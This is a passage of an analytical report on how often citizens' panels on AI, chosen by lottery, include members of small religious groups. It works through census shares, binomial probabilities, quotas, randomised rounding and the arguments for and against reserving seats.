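# How many members of a small faith a citizens' panel on AI needs

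## How panels on AI are chosen by lot, and whether anyone asks about religion

A citizens' panel, which many organisers call a citizens' assembly, is a group of usually 50 to 300 residents who meet to learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. Members are chosen by lottery, a method called sortition, and do not stand for election or represent an organisation. Sortition is attractive because it can produce a small copy of the population, including carers, students and pensioners as well as the people who usually attend public meetings. Panels mostly advise. The organisers of Belgium's panel on artificial intelligence told Wetherall-Grujić that they did not mean to replace legislators (*How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI*, 2024).

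If a religious group makes up 1% of the population, its proportional share of a 60-seat panel is 0.6 of a seat, and chance will often leave it with none. In this report, "small faith" means any religious group with about 2% of the population or less, and also non-believers in countries where they are that rare. Their absence would hardly matter on some subjects, but it is more of a concern on AI. Belgium's panel debated how far machines should decide in medicine and in war, and religious traditions have old and differing views on both.

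### From invitation to recommendation

Organisers start with a list of people or addresses and invite several thousand at random. Belgium's foreign ministry, which ran the 2024 panel, posted 16,200 letters to fill 60 seats. Belgium's EU presidency counted 1,170 positive replies, or 7.22%, in its report *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), though the ministry's web page (FPS Foreign Affairs) gives 1,070. Most people never answer. Eva Dalyan, a care worker who joined a German panel this year, first thought her invitation was a joke, according to an interview quoted in Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026).

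The panel is drawn from a pool of people who answer the invitation, and because some groups volunteer more than others, the pool starts to differ from the population. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the clearest figures, from an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire on AI, and 177 of those respondents also offered to take part for four days. The share with a university-level education was 44.0% among all respondents and 49.2% among volunteers, while the share who placed themselves on the political right was 11.2% among respondents and 6.8% among volunteers. These figures leave out an earlier stage of self-selection, since about nine in ten recipients did not answer the letter, which was about a technical subject.

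Quotas are the usual remedy. A quota sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of members with some characteristic. For example, a 60-seat panel might have to include between 29 and 31 women and between 10 and 13 people over 65. In stratified sortition, the organisers hold the lottery within those limits, typically using a computer program that looks for groups of 60 that meet all the quotas. EPFL used a looser version, in which the organisers adjusted each volunteer's probability of selection to bring the panel closer to their targets. This worked better for some characteristics than for others. The university-educated share fell to 37.5% in the final group, below its level among the respondents, while the right-leaning share recovered only to 8.1%, or three of the 37 people who answered the question.

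Organisers can also act at the invitation stage. The Belgian team knew that people in poorer circumstances volunteer less, so it drew half its invitees from the group with less favourable socioeconomic characteristics.

Organisers almost everywhere set quotas for gender, age, place of residence and education. Some add ethnic background, income or occupation, and a few add people's prior attitude to the topic. The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, lists state, size of municipality, age, gender and highest qualification in its method for random selection. A quota controls only the characteristic it names, so a panel can match the population on sex, age, region and schooling and still have no Sikh or Jewish member. Without a quota for religion, the number of members from a small faith depends on chance and on any bias already in the pool.

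Members hear and question experts, but they do most of their talking at tables, which are small groups of perhaps six to fifteen people with a facilitator. EPFL's 40 members split into five working groups of about eight people. The Belgian members rotated between subgroups so that they could discuss several themes. The full panel then amends the tables' drafts and votes on them. In Belgium, the members approved all nine of their key messages almost unanimously. One man abstained on the message about human control of AI, although he agreed with it, because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

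### Four assemblies on AI

Belgium's panel is the best documented. Its 60 members met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to consider how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. The organisers stratified the selection by seven criteria: language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation, origin and eligibility to vote in European elections. Religion is not among them, and it is also missing from the published table of members, which covers region, gender, language, age and education. The closest the organisers came to mentioning religion was in the catering arrangements, which took account of dietary preferences and gave halal as an example.

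Selecting people by "origin" could indirectly increase religious variety. FPS Foreign Affairs describes what seems to be the same criterion as the nationality of the person's mother. That will tend to bring in members of families that migrated recently, some of whom belong to small faiths. But it is a poor substitute for asking about religion, because it cannot identify a convert to Buddhism or a Jewish member whose family has held Belgian citizenship for generations, or distinguish a Hindu from a Christian when both their mothers were Indian citizens. The composition table has no row for origin either, so outsiders cannot check the panel's mix of origins.

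The Belgian team did make room for some small groups. It wanted two of the 60 members to come from the German-speaking Community, which has less than 1% of Belgium's population and would proportionally get about half a seat. It sent 200 extra letters there to find them. It also treated Brussels as an eleventh province to ensure a place for Dutch speakers from the capital. Young people got more than their proportional share, with 23 of the 60 seats going to people aged 16 to 24. The organisers argued that this group was about to vote in a European election for the first time, and that children under 16 have no say at all. It is unclear whether the plan for the German speakers succeeded, because the final table lists 35 Dutch speakers and 25 French speakers but has no line for German.

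EPFL's assembly met over two weekends in November 2025 and, with 40 members, was smaller than most panels. The organisers set no single question. They wanted to hear the members' perceptions, concerns and expectations of AI and to end with concrete proposals. The members chose five issues, from the role of the state to the labelling of human work, and made 20 proposals under them. The selection criteria were canton, sex, education, age and political orientation. The EPFL AI Center also describes the members' nationality, country of birth, employment and household finances in general terms, but does not mention religion. The canton of Jura ended up with 20% of the seats and Neuchâtel with 7.5%, which the organisers attributed to a few refusals and replacements as well as the luck of the draw. A small faith's share of the seats can be skewed even more easily, because nobody sets a target for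 it as the organisers did for cantons.

The German assembly was a project of the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose members approved the topic in December 2025 on a joint motion of four parties, according to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* (2026). It met from April to June 2026 and asked how digital progress and AI can support a self-determined life into old age, including for people who are ill or need care. The nexus Institute, which designed and ran it with the consultancy ifok, planned for 80 members; Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for citizen participation, puts the final number at 78. The draw had an extra stage, in which the organisers first picked 20 towns and municipalities at random, balanced by district and size. They then drew 5,000 residents aged 16 and over from the registers of those places, and 376 applied. The members'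 recommendations included a chatbot as the central contact point for questions about long-term care and the wide use of robots in nursing homes.

Mehr Demokratie gives the criteria as age, gender, origin, size of community and education. The nexus Institute writes "regional origin" instead of "origin", which would mean geography rather than migration or ethnicity. Neither mentions religion. In its resolution, the parliament had asked for attention to "diversity and inclusion" and named shift workers and single parents as examples, so religion could be considered but did not have to be. Panels on AI have taken up care in old age, among other topics, and there faith plausibly makes a practical difference. It can affect what people eat, who may wash them and how they wish to die, and a care robot or chatbot has to fit in with that.

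The Scottish event often mentioned alongside these panels did not choose its participants by lot, so it had no quotas to set. The University of Edinburgh held it on 26 March 2026, and its web page for the event, *Data and AI Exchange* (2026), describes 99 representatives from across Scottish and UK public life. They spent one day working on what the two governments' ambitions for AI require in practice. The university's announcement, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, calls the event a stakeholder assembly, with participants from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic society and the wider public. It does not mention religion. The event produced a recommendation that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with members chosen at random to reflect the population, which would require its designers to decide which characteristics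 to count.

There is no public sign that the organisers of any of the four asked about religion, set a quota for it or reported it. They may have asked on a registration form and not published the answers. Data-protection law treats religious belief as sensitive information, which gives them a reason for caution. Outsiders can't tell whether the three lottery panels had any members from small faiths, or whether people from small faiths were less willing to volunteer.

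Newer initiatives have not changed this so far. In May 2026 California opened a public consultation on AI and jobs. Cosio Moreno and Krumrei (2026), in *California wants to hear from you*, describe it as an invitation to every resident, with live discussions to follow for those who want them, so participants are not drawn by lot. Two other texts propose panels that do not exist yet. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly representative of humanity's diversity to decide how fast the most advanced systems should develop. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years and choose three "constitutions" for AI models, documents in which developers set out the values their models should follow. A company would have to adopt one of the three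 to win federal contracts. The council's task would be much more consequential than advising a state parliament about care apps, and it would involve choosing between sets of values for a country where several world religions each have about one adherent in every hundred adults.

### How large the faiths are

The census in England and Wales includes an optional question on religion. The United States census has no such question, so the best figures there come from surveys, especially the Religious Landscape Study, for which the Pew Research Center interviewed nearly 37,000 adults in 2023 and 2024. The table compares Pew's rounded results with the Office for National Statistics' figures from the 2021 census.

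| Group | England and Wales, all ages, 2021 | United States, adults, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 46.2% | 62% |
| No religion | 37.2% | 29% |
| Muslim | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hindu | 1.7% | 1% |
| Sikh | 0.9% | no separate figure |
| Jewish | 0.5% | 2% |
| Buddhist | 0.5% | 1% |

A further 0.6% in England and Wales named another religion and 6.0% did not answer.

Some minorities are therefore large enough to expect several seats. By simple proportion, Muslims in England and Wales would have six or seven seats on a panel of 100, and about four on a panel the size of Belgium's. People there without a religion would have more than a third of the seats. In the United States they would have 29 out of 100, though most of them told Pew that they were "nothing in particular", and only 5% of adults called themselves atheists. In countries such as Indonesia or Pakistan, nearly everybody reports a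 religion, so a lottery is likely to miss non-believers.

The number of members from a faith also depends on where a panel recruits. Hinduism is a small faith in England and Wales as a whole, but Hindus were 17.9% of Leicester's population in 2021, so a panel drawn from that city would have plenty of Hindu members even if nobody selected for religion.

The broad headings also hide smaller groups. Latter-day Saints are about 2% of American adults but are counted within the Christian total. Some 25,000 people in England and Wales wrote in that they were Jains, roughly one person in 2,400, so even a panel of 300 would most likely have none. This complicates adding religion to the list of quotas. Organisers with 100 seats would probably merge everyone outside the three largest groups into one category of "other religions", which comes to 4.2% in England and Wales. A quota of four seats for that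 category would guarantee four people from it, but not a member of any particular faith, such as a Sikh or a Jew.

Belgium's organisers tried to make the panel reflect the population as closely as possible, but made exceptions for young people and for a language community with less than 1% of the population. Hardly anyone would call those exceptions improper. Organisers in Belgium, Switzerland and Germany made no such exception for any faith. People who accept selection by lot still disagree about whether that was an oversight or the right decision, and about what, if anything, organisers owe to groups that proportional selection leaves out.

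## How many members of a small faith a panel will contain

A small faith's share of the population, p, and the number of seats on the panel, n, determine how often a lottery leaves the faith out, how often it selects several members, and what a quota on religion would change. Knowing this helps when considering what organisers owe to small faiths.

### Drawing members without a quota on religion

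Suppose the organisers fill every seat with a randomly chosen resident. Each seat then goes to a member of the faith with probability p, the faith's share of residents, and a panel of n seats contains np members on average. A faith with 1% of residents therefore averages one member on a panel of 100.

An average of one does not mean that most panels have one. Each seat goes to someone outside the faith with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this means multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times, which gives 0.366. More than a third of such panels would have no member of the faith. The chance of exactly m members comes from the binomial formula,

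C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the n seats the members occupy. In the same example the formula gives 0.370 for one member and 0.185 for two. Subtracting the chances of none, one and two from 1 leaves 0.079, or about 8%, for three or more.

A lottery cannot pick the same person twice, so the binomial formula slightly overstates the spread. *No Stratification Without Representation* (Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia, 2019) gives the exact variance as np(1 − p) × (N − n)/(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. For 100 seats and a city of a million people, the correction is about a hundredth of one per cent, so the table omits it.

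| Share of population | Seats | Average members | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 | 77.8% | 19.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 60.6% | 30.4% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 150 | 0.75 | 47.1% | 35.5% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 300 | 1.5 | 22.2% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 19.1% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 60.5% | 30.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 36.6% | 37.0% | 18.5% | 7.9% |
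| 1% | 150 | 1.5 | 22.1% | 33.6% | 25.2% | 19.1% |
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 4.9% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 57.8% |
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 36.4% | 37.2% | 18.6% | 7.8% |
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 13.3% | 27.1% | 27.3% | 32.3% |
| 2% | 150 | 3 | 4.8% | 14.8% | 22.5% | 57.9% |
| 2% | 300 | 6 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 94.0% |

Rows with the same average are almost identical. For example, a faith of 1% on a panel of 150 seats has almost the same chances as a faith of 0.5% on a panel of 300. When a faith's share of the population, p, is small, the chance that a panel of n seats has no member of it is very close to e^(−np), which depends only on the average, np. With an average of one member, about 37% of panels have none. With an average of two, about 14% have none, and with an average of three, about 5%. So a faith needs an average of about three members before organisers can be 95% sure of getting at least one. That takes 299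 seats for a faith of 1%, 149 for a faith of 2%, and 598 for a faith of 0.5%. To be 95% sure of at least three members from a faith of 1%, organisers would need 628 seats, about twice as many as the largest panels have.

Most panels have well under 100 members. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports a median of 40 participants in the OECD's database of such exercises on all subjects, with three quarters of cases under 78. A faith held by 1% of the population would be missing from 67% of panels of 40 and 46% of panels of 78.

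Large groups do not have this problem. In an Equality by Lot blog post about the 2019 paper, Paul Gölz estimates that if selection ignored gender, about 15% of random panels the size of Ireland's 99-member assembly would have 45 women or fewer, when their proportional share was nearly 51. Women would be visibly underrepresented on such a panel, but not absent. The standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter around an average, is about five seats for women on a panel of this size, or a tenth of their average number. For a faith of 1% on a panel of 100, it is about one seat, which is as large as the average number.

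All these figures assume that members of the faith volunteer as readily as everyone else. If they volunteer half as often, and nobody corrects for it, p is effectively half as large.

### Several small faiths at once

The odds are worse for a panel meant to include every small faith. The 2021 census of England and Wales has four named groups under 2%: Hindus (1.7%), Sikhs (0.9%), Jews (0.5%) and Buddhists (0.5%). A panel of 100 chosen by plain lottery would have no Hindus 18% of the time, no Sikhs 40% of the time, and no Jews 61% of the time, with the same chance of having no Buddhists. These chances add up to an average of 1.8 missing faiths per panel.

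The chance that a panel misses at least one of the four faiths is the sum of the chances of missing each one, minus the chances of missing each pair, plus the chances of missing each set of three, minus the chance of missing all four. The terms after the first sum correct for panels that miss several faiths at once. The result is 99% for a panel of 50, 93% for a panel of 100, and 44% for a panel of 300. A panel would need about 740 seats for a 95% chance of including all four.

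Almost every panel of 100 would include someone from the four faiths, which together make up 3.6% of the population. Only about 3% of panels would miss all of them. But which faiths are included depends largely on chance. An organiser who sees two Hindus and a Buddhist on a finished panel may well think the lottery was enough to represent religious minorities.

The usual quotas for region, age, sex and education could in principle help, because people who share a faith are not spread evenly across those categories. Benadè and his co-authors proved that stratifying on visible characteristics can greatly reduce the variance in the number of seats another group gets, if that group is common in some strata and rare in others. In their tests on American survey data with a panel of 50, careful stratification by hand in several cases reduced the variance by more than adding four seats to the panel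 would have.

The groups in those tests were people who shared a political attitude, though, and small faiths gain much less. Hindus make up 5.1% of London's population, three times their national share (Office for National Statistics, *Religion, England and Wales*, 2022). London has about 15% of the population of England and Wales, so the Hindu share elsewhere is about 1.1%. If organisers reserve 15 of 100 seats for Londoners, the chance of a panel with no Hindu is 0.949^15 × 0.989^85, or 17.8%, compared with 18.0% without the regional quota. The gain is small because the reduction in variance depends on the squared difference between the faith's share in each region and its share overall, which is small for a group that is rare nearly everywhere. A quota on ethnic background would probably do more for Hindus and Sikhs in England, but not for a faith whose members come from many ethnic groups.

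### The same arithmetic in a jury case

American judges have considered these probabilities when deciding how small a jury can be. A jury of five convicted Claude Ballew, an Atlanta cinema manager, of showing an obscene film, and he argued that five jurors were too few. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment against him in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978). Justice Blackmun's opinion, which only Justice Stevens joined, relied partly on the chance that a small jury contains no member of a minority.

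Blackmun considered a minority that makes up 10% of the community. If juries are selected at random, 28.2% of juries of twelve (0.9^12, by the formula above) and 53.1% of juries of six (0.9^6) would have no minority member. He added that 34% of juries of twelve could be expected to have two minority members, but only 11% of juries of six. Those figures are correct for at least two members; for exactly two, they would be 23% and 10%. He considered the second member because research on groups suggested that people hold to a minority view more often when at least one other person supports them.

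A 60-seat panel, the size of Belgium's, would have an average of 0.6 members from a faith that makes up 1% of the population, and would have no members of it 54.7% of the time. This is almost the same position as that of Blackmun's minority on a jury of six, which also averages 0.6 of a seat.

Georgia argued that its juries represented the community adequately because the state did not arbitrarily exclude any class of people. Blackmun accepted that nobody had shown discrimination, but he counted the loss of representation as one of several factors against the smaller jury. Panel organisers could make Georgia's argument too, since none of them bars a small faith. Blackmun reasoned, however, that a body can be too small to represent a community even when selection is fair.

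The case helps much less in deciding how small is too small. The opinion reaffirmed that juries of six are constitutional, even though more than half of them would have no member of a 10% minority. With five jurors the figure rises only to 59%. Blackmun admitted that he saw no clear line between five and six, and Justice Powell, writing for himself and two others, thought a line had to be drawn somewhere. A Georgia jury had to be unanimous, so a single juror could prevent a conviction. One member of an advisory panel has no such power, so a faith loses less voting power by having no member on a panel than by having none on a jury.

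### What a proportional quota on religion changes

Now suppose the organisers do ask about religion and set a quota for each faith by multiplying its share by the number of seats and rounding up or down to a whole number. The four faiths would get the following.

| Faith | Share | 50 seats | 100 seats | 300 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindus | 1.7% | 0.85: 0 or 1 | 1.7: 1 or 2 | 5.1: 5 or 6 |
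| Sikhs | 0.9% | 0.45: 0 or 1 | 0.9: 0 or 1 | 2.7: 2 or 3 |
| Jews | 0.5% | 0.25: 0 or 1 | 0.5: 0 or 1 | 1.5: 1 or 2 |
| Buddhists | 0.5% | 0.25: 0 or 1 | 0.5: 0 or 1 | 1.5: 1 or 2 |

"Zero or one" fairly describes how many members a small faith can expect on a panel of 50, and mostly holds for a panel of 100, but not for the largest panels. With 300 seats and a proportional quota, all four faiths are certain to be present, and Hindus have at least five members. Without the quota, 44% of panels that size would lack at least one of the four.

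A quota of this kind removes most of the chance variation in how many members of a faith are on the panel, but the average stays at np. If a faith makes up exactly 1% of the population, a lottery for a panel of 100 selects no members 37% of the time, one member 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The quota selects one member every time, so the faith is always represented but never by more than one person. Organisers who want three members from such a faith on a panel of 100 have to give it more than its proportional share, which is a different policy and needs its own justification.

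### Randomised rounding

The table does not show who decides whether a panel has zero Sikhs or one. If organisers always round 0.45 down, no Sikh ever sits on a panel of 50. If they always round it up, each Sikh has more than twice the average person's chance of selection. Either way, they give up the equal chance that makes a lottery attractive.

The solution is to round at random, with probabilities that preserve the average. In Gölz's example, women were due about 50.66 of the 99 seats on the Irish panel, so they should get 51 seats in about 66% of draws and 50 in the rest. Similarly, Sikhs would get a seat on a panel of 50 in 45% of draws, and Jews would get a seat on a panel of 100 in half of draws.

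This is hard with many groups because the rounded numbers must add up to n and careless rounding can introduce new luck. Benadè and colleagues proposed a method called block rounding. The organisers list the whole population group by group and divide the list into n equal blocks, one for each seat. If a block contains only one group, that group gets the seat. If a block contains two groups, a weighted draw decides between them, so a group with 30% of the people in the block has a 30% chance of the seat. The organisers hold a separate draw for each such block and then pick the individuals at random within each group.

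For a panel of 100, the line could start with people without a religion (37.2%), followed by Muslims (6.5%), Hindus (1.7%) and then everyone else. Hindus would stand between 43.7% and 45.4% of the way along, filling the last three tenths of block 44, all of block 45 and the first four tenths of block 46. They would be certain of the seat from block 45, with a 0.3 chance of the seat from block 44 and a 0.4 chance of the seat from block 46. They would get one seat in 42% of cases, two in 46% and three in 12%, for an average of 1.7, which matches their share of the line.

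Three seats is more than the table allows. Block rounding can give a group one seat more or one seat fewer than the usual range. If the Hindus filled nine tenths of one block and eight tenths of the next, they would lose both draws 2% of the time and get no seats. Moving them to the front of the line prevents this, because they then fill all of block 1 and seven tenths of block 2, and always get one or two seats.

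The paper's main theorem is that stratifying in this way cannot increase the variance of any group's seats, compared with a plain lottery, by more than a factor of (N − 1)/(N − n). For the Irish assembly the factor was about 1.00003. The theorem applies only if every stratum is large enough to be due at least one seat on average. On a panel of 100, the Hindus meet this condition but the Sikhs, Jews and Buddhists do not, so organisers would have to merge those three with each other or with a larger group for the theorem to apply.

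A weighted draw can still allocate a fraction of a seat, but rounding cannot make up for the shortage of seats. If Jews and Buddhists are placed next to each other and together fill one block, every panel will include exactly one of the two faiths. A different scheme could seat both in half of the draws and neither in the other half. Each faith must be absent half the time to keep its members' chances equal to everyone else's, so at least 50% of panels of 100 will lack one of them under any method. That is still much better than the plain lottery, which misses at least one of the four faiths 93% of the time.

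Few organisers round at random in this way. More often they write the quota as a range, and a range of "0 to 1" does not ensure that a faith is present, since zero satisfies it. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that the selection programs then in use did not control each person's chance of a seat. One program they tested on a real panel gave some people less than half the chance they would have had in an equal lottery. A faith with a range of "0 to 1" could therefore get no seats much more often than its share warrants, without anybody intending it.

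Their own algorithm keeps the chances nearly equal and also respects quotas, but within a wide tolerance. Its theorem allows each quota to be off by as many seats as there are characteristics with quotas, plus a margin that shrinks as the organisers send more invitations. Belgium used seven criteria. With religion as an eighth, the theorem would guarantee no seats to a group due fewer than eight, because the minimum would be below zero. This is a worst case, and the algorithm came close to proportional numbers in a test with data from a real panel. Like the theorem on block rounding, this one applies only if every group with a quota deserves at least one seat.

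### Which groups are entitled to a seat

The condition turns up again in recent theory about what a representative panel is, where it becomes a rule about who can complain. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, start from the idea that any part of the population may claim seats in proportion to its size. The clearest wording is in Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*. On a panel of k seats, a group that makes up at least q/k of the population is entitled to up to q of them. (The papers write k for the number of seats, which is n in the calculations above.)

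One seat therefore requires 2% of the population on a panel of 50, 1% on a panel of 100, and a third of 1% on a panel of 300. Three seats require 6%, 3% and 1%. In effect, the rule always rounds down. Hindus in England and Wales could claim no seats on a panel of 50, one on a panel of 100 and five on a panel of 300. Sikhs, at 0.9%, could claim no seats on a panel of 100, although randomised rounding would give them one nine times out of ten.

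It makes sense to stop at 1/k because a population cannot contain more than k separate groups of that size, so k seats are enough to give each group one. If groups of half that size could each claim a seat, there might be twice as many claims as seats. Kalaycı and Micha illustrate the problem with four seats and four groups, which make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the population. The largest group gets two seats and the second largest gets one, so only one of the two smallest groups can have the last seat. They then ask whether a series of panels could take turns.

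Under the rule, a faith below 1/k is not entitled to a seat on every panel, but it can still have members on some. Its members keep their equal chance in the lottery, and the rule allows organisers to seat one of them for other reasons. A faith just below the threshold does not deserve much less than one just above it, since the threshold exists because nobody can fill nine tenths of a seat.

What counts as representation also matters. Ebadian and Micha assume a measure of distance between people, built from whichever characteristics seem relevant, instead of listing groups in advance. They treat a person as well represented if some members of the panel are close to them. A panel fails the test if a group could use the seats it is entitled to in a way that brings all of its members closer to their representatives. If the organisers measure distance by age, sex, region and education, a Sikh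 woman of 40 counts as represented by any woman of about her age, region and schooling, regardless of faith. If they give religion a lot of weight, a Sikh is represented by another Sikh, or failing that by a member of whichever faith the organisers have placed nearest. The organisers cannot work out mathematically whether that should be Hinduism or Islam, or whether a devout Sikh is closer to a devout Catholic than to someone who has stopped practising.

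A panel that passes the test exactly may not exist, so the paper's algorithm approximates one. It gathers similar people until they amount to one seat's worth of the population, then draws one person from among them. Everyone has an equal chance of selection. The algorithm guarantees that no group with a valid claim could use its seats to bring all its members more than six times closer to their representatives. A plain lottery offers no such guarantee, and in the paper's experiments it often failed badly when the population fell into tight clusters and people cared only about having a few panel members close to them. A small, cohesive faith might well be such a cluster, but if it makes up less than 1/k of the population, it will share its draw with outsiders and can again expect only a fraction of a seat.

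### Branches and combinations

The calculations so far treat each faith as one group, which makes the odds look better than they are. Suppose that a faith of 1% has two branches of equal size and that a member of one cannot really speak for the other. A panel of 300 has a 95% chance of including somebody from the faith, but only a 60% chance of including both branches. On a panel of 100, the figures are 63% and 15%. A quota for the whole faith does not determine which branch its members come from. Most faiths have such divisions. American Muslims, about 1% of adults, include both Sunnis and Shias. Orthodox and Reform Jews might not accept each other as representatives, and the same is true of Buddhists from different traditions.

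The ONS publishes a detailed classification with 58 groups, based on what people wrote in the space for "any other religion". It includes 74,000 Pagans, 10,000 people who gave their religion as Ravidassia, a movement with roots in Sikhism, and 4,000 Zoroastrians. These counts may miss members of smaller traditions who ticked one of the main boxes instead. If the counts are accurate, a panel of 300 would have no Pagan 69% of the time and no Zoroastrian 98% of the time. For a 95% chance of including one Zoroastrian, the panel would need about 45,000 seats. Quotas cannot cover every group in the classification, so organisers who want to include small faiths have to decide how small a group can be and still have a quota.

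Sex, age and other characteristics divide a faith into still smaller groups. On a panel of 300 with a proportional quota, Sikhs get three seats in 70% of draws and two in the rest. If Sikh men and women are equally numerous and volunteer equally, three members will all be the same sex a quarter of the time, and two members half the time. So on about a third of these panels, the Sikh members would all be men or all be women. The ordinary quota for women does not prevent this, because it applies to the panel as a whole. Flanigan and colleagues similarly note that a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but the wrong number of young women.

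Setting a quota for every combination of characteristics is not practical. Kalaycı and Micha count more than 700 separate groups from six characteristics with three values each. Spada and Peixoto calculate how large a panel would have to be to include every combination of age, income, education, place and sex. With five equal groups for each of the first four and two for sex, it would need 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2, or 1,250 people. If the smallest group in one of the five-group categories is a tenth of the population, a 10 replaces one of the fives and the number rises to 2,500. For a minority of 1%, a 100 replaces the five, so the panel would need 25,000 people to include just one person from each of the rarest combinations.

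## The case for leaving small faiths to the lottery

No panel can seat a member of every small faith, so organisers could reasonably stop trying. They would still set quotas for age, sex or region, but would leave religion out and accept whichever believers the lottery selects. The organisers of the AI panels appear to have done this, without publishing a reason. Most of the good arguments for this policy do not assume that religion is unimportant.

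### Equal chances

On the usual account, a lottery is fair because each person has the same chance of a seat. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, call this selection fairness, and an essay in The Conversation lists it as one of the attractions of citizens' assemblies. Nobody has to prove that their identity matters or compete with other groups for recognition. A Sikh and a Methodist have the same chance, and if a panel has no Sikh, nobody has decided to exclude Sikhs. Guaranteeing a seat to a faith too small to be due one by its share of the population gives its members a better chance than everyone else.

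This is a good objection to a floor, but not to a proportional quota with randomised rounding, which keeps everyone's chances equal.

Real panels do not give everyone an equal chance anyway. In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethical questions in medicine, ran a citizens' jury on whether England should legalise assisted dying. *Exploring public views on assisted dying in England* (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses and got 147 volunteers. When so few people respond, an unweighted lottery tends to favour the socially advantaged, the partisan and the confident, according to The Conversation. A proportional quota would correct that for a faith whose members seldom volunteer, so anyone who cares about equal chances has a reason to want one.

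### Competition between quotas

The essay also points out that matching a small assembly to the population on sex, age, education and region makes it impossible to match it on other things, such as beliefs. Each new quota rules out some otherwise acceptable panels, and a quota for a very small group rules out a great many. If members of a faith with 1% of the population volunteered at the average rate, a pool of 147 would include one or two of them on average, but 23% of such pools would include none, and no selection method could then meet the quota. If the only Sikh in the pool is a retired graduate from London, a rule requiring one Sikh guarantees her selection, and she fills places in the age, education and region quotas that other people could have won.

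That drawback is real, but every other quota has a similar one, and organisers accept it when they think a characteristic matters enough. The essay argues that democratic equality does not require seats in proportion to a group's size, but it does not conclude that organisers should leave small groups to chance. It supports extra seats for people whose disadvantages make it hard for them to take part and be heard as equals, such as homeless people and the chronically ill. A congregation of recent refugees might well qualify, while a prosperous, long-established one might not, though its members could still face hostility. So the essay supports guaranteed seats for some small faiths at most, and more because of disadvantage than belief.

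### Deciding which faiths count

To set a quota on religion, an organiser needs a list of religions. They would have to decide whether followers of Ravidassia count as Sikhs, whether humanists are a separate group, and whether someone raised Jewish who does not practise can fill a Jewish seat. A public body that makes these decisions is ranking religions, which many people think the state should not do. A lottery without a religious quota avoids these decisions.

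In *How representative is it really?*, Kyle Redman, who designs and runs panels, debates a version of this question with Spada and Peixoto. Redman says that organisers have to limit which characteristics a panel represents, because no workable panel can represent every combination of them. He would call panels broadly representative, though not statistically so. Spada and Peixoto reply that the sampling strategy is a political decision and that organisers have to justify it politically.

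Their reply makes it harder to set quotas for some faiths and not others without giving a reason, and harder to treat the absence of religion as neutral. An organiser who sets quotas for seven characteristics has already decided which differences between people matter. Spada and Peixoto accept that a small sample can be justified if it makes up for a past failure to include some group, and organisers could make that case for a faith. They would have to name the faith and defend the choice in public, which is uncomfortable, but the Belgian organisers did the same for young people and German speakers.

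### Citizens or spokespeople

Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that Parliament was the deliberative assembly of one nation and that its members should not act as ambassadors for separate interests. The argument is stronger for a panel chosen by lot, because its members have no electors. The Nuffield jurors took much the same view of their role. Hopkins and colleagues report that they wanted assisted dying considered at the level of society, beyond individual interests and preferences. A Hindu nurse on a citizens' panel may want to talk about hospital staffing. If she knows that she holds the Hindu seat, she may feel obliged to give a Hindu opinion, and the others may expect one, even though nobody in her faith chose her to give it.

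One member might also be unable to represent her faith if it is divided. She could give the rest of the panel the false impression that its members agree, which is arguably worse than the panel knowing it has heard from none of them.

These are serious objections to a single reserved seat, but a lottery produces lone members too. When a plain lottery for 100 seats selects anybody from a faith of 1%, it selects exactly one person 58% of the time. She is in much the same position as a member seated by a quota, and organisers need not tell the other members which quotas anyone fills. Women on panels are also chosen under a quota, and hardly anyone regards them as delegates for women, presumably because there are so many of them that they visibly disagree. The essay in The Conversation draws on the political theorist Anne Phillips to argue for seating enough members of a group that others take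 its internal differences seriously. If one believer cannot speak for a divided tradition, that is at least as good a reason to seat several as to seat none.

A panel member can also know something about a faith without speaking for it. A Muslim member with no authority over doctrine can still tell the panel how a care home handled her father's prayers.

### Whether the panel would decide differently

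The most technical defence of the lottery concerns the decision itself. Brustle and colleagues adopt the political scientist James Fishkin's standard that a panel's decision should be close to what the whole population would decide if it deliberated. They then ask how large a random panel must be to meet that standard.

In one of their models, a panel divides a public budget among m projects. Every person has a cost between 0 and 1 for each possible division, where 0 means that they are perfectly content and 1 is the worst outcome. The social cost of a division is the average over the population. Suppose that the panel picks the division with the lowest average cost among its own members. The paper proves that the expected social cost will be within ε of the best achievable if the number of members is of the order of

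(1/ε²) × m × log(1/ε).

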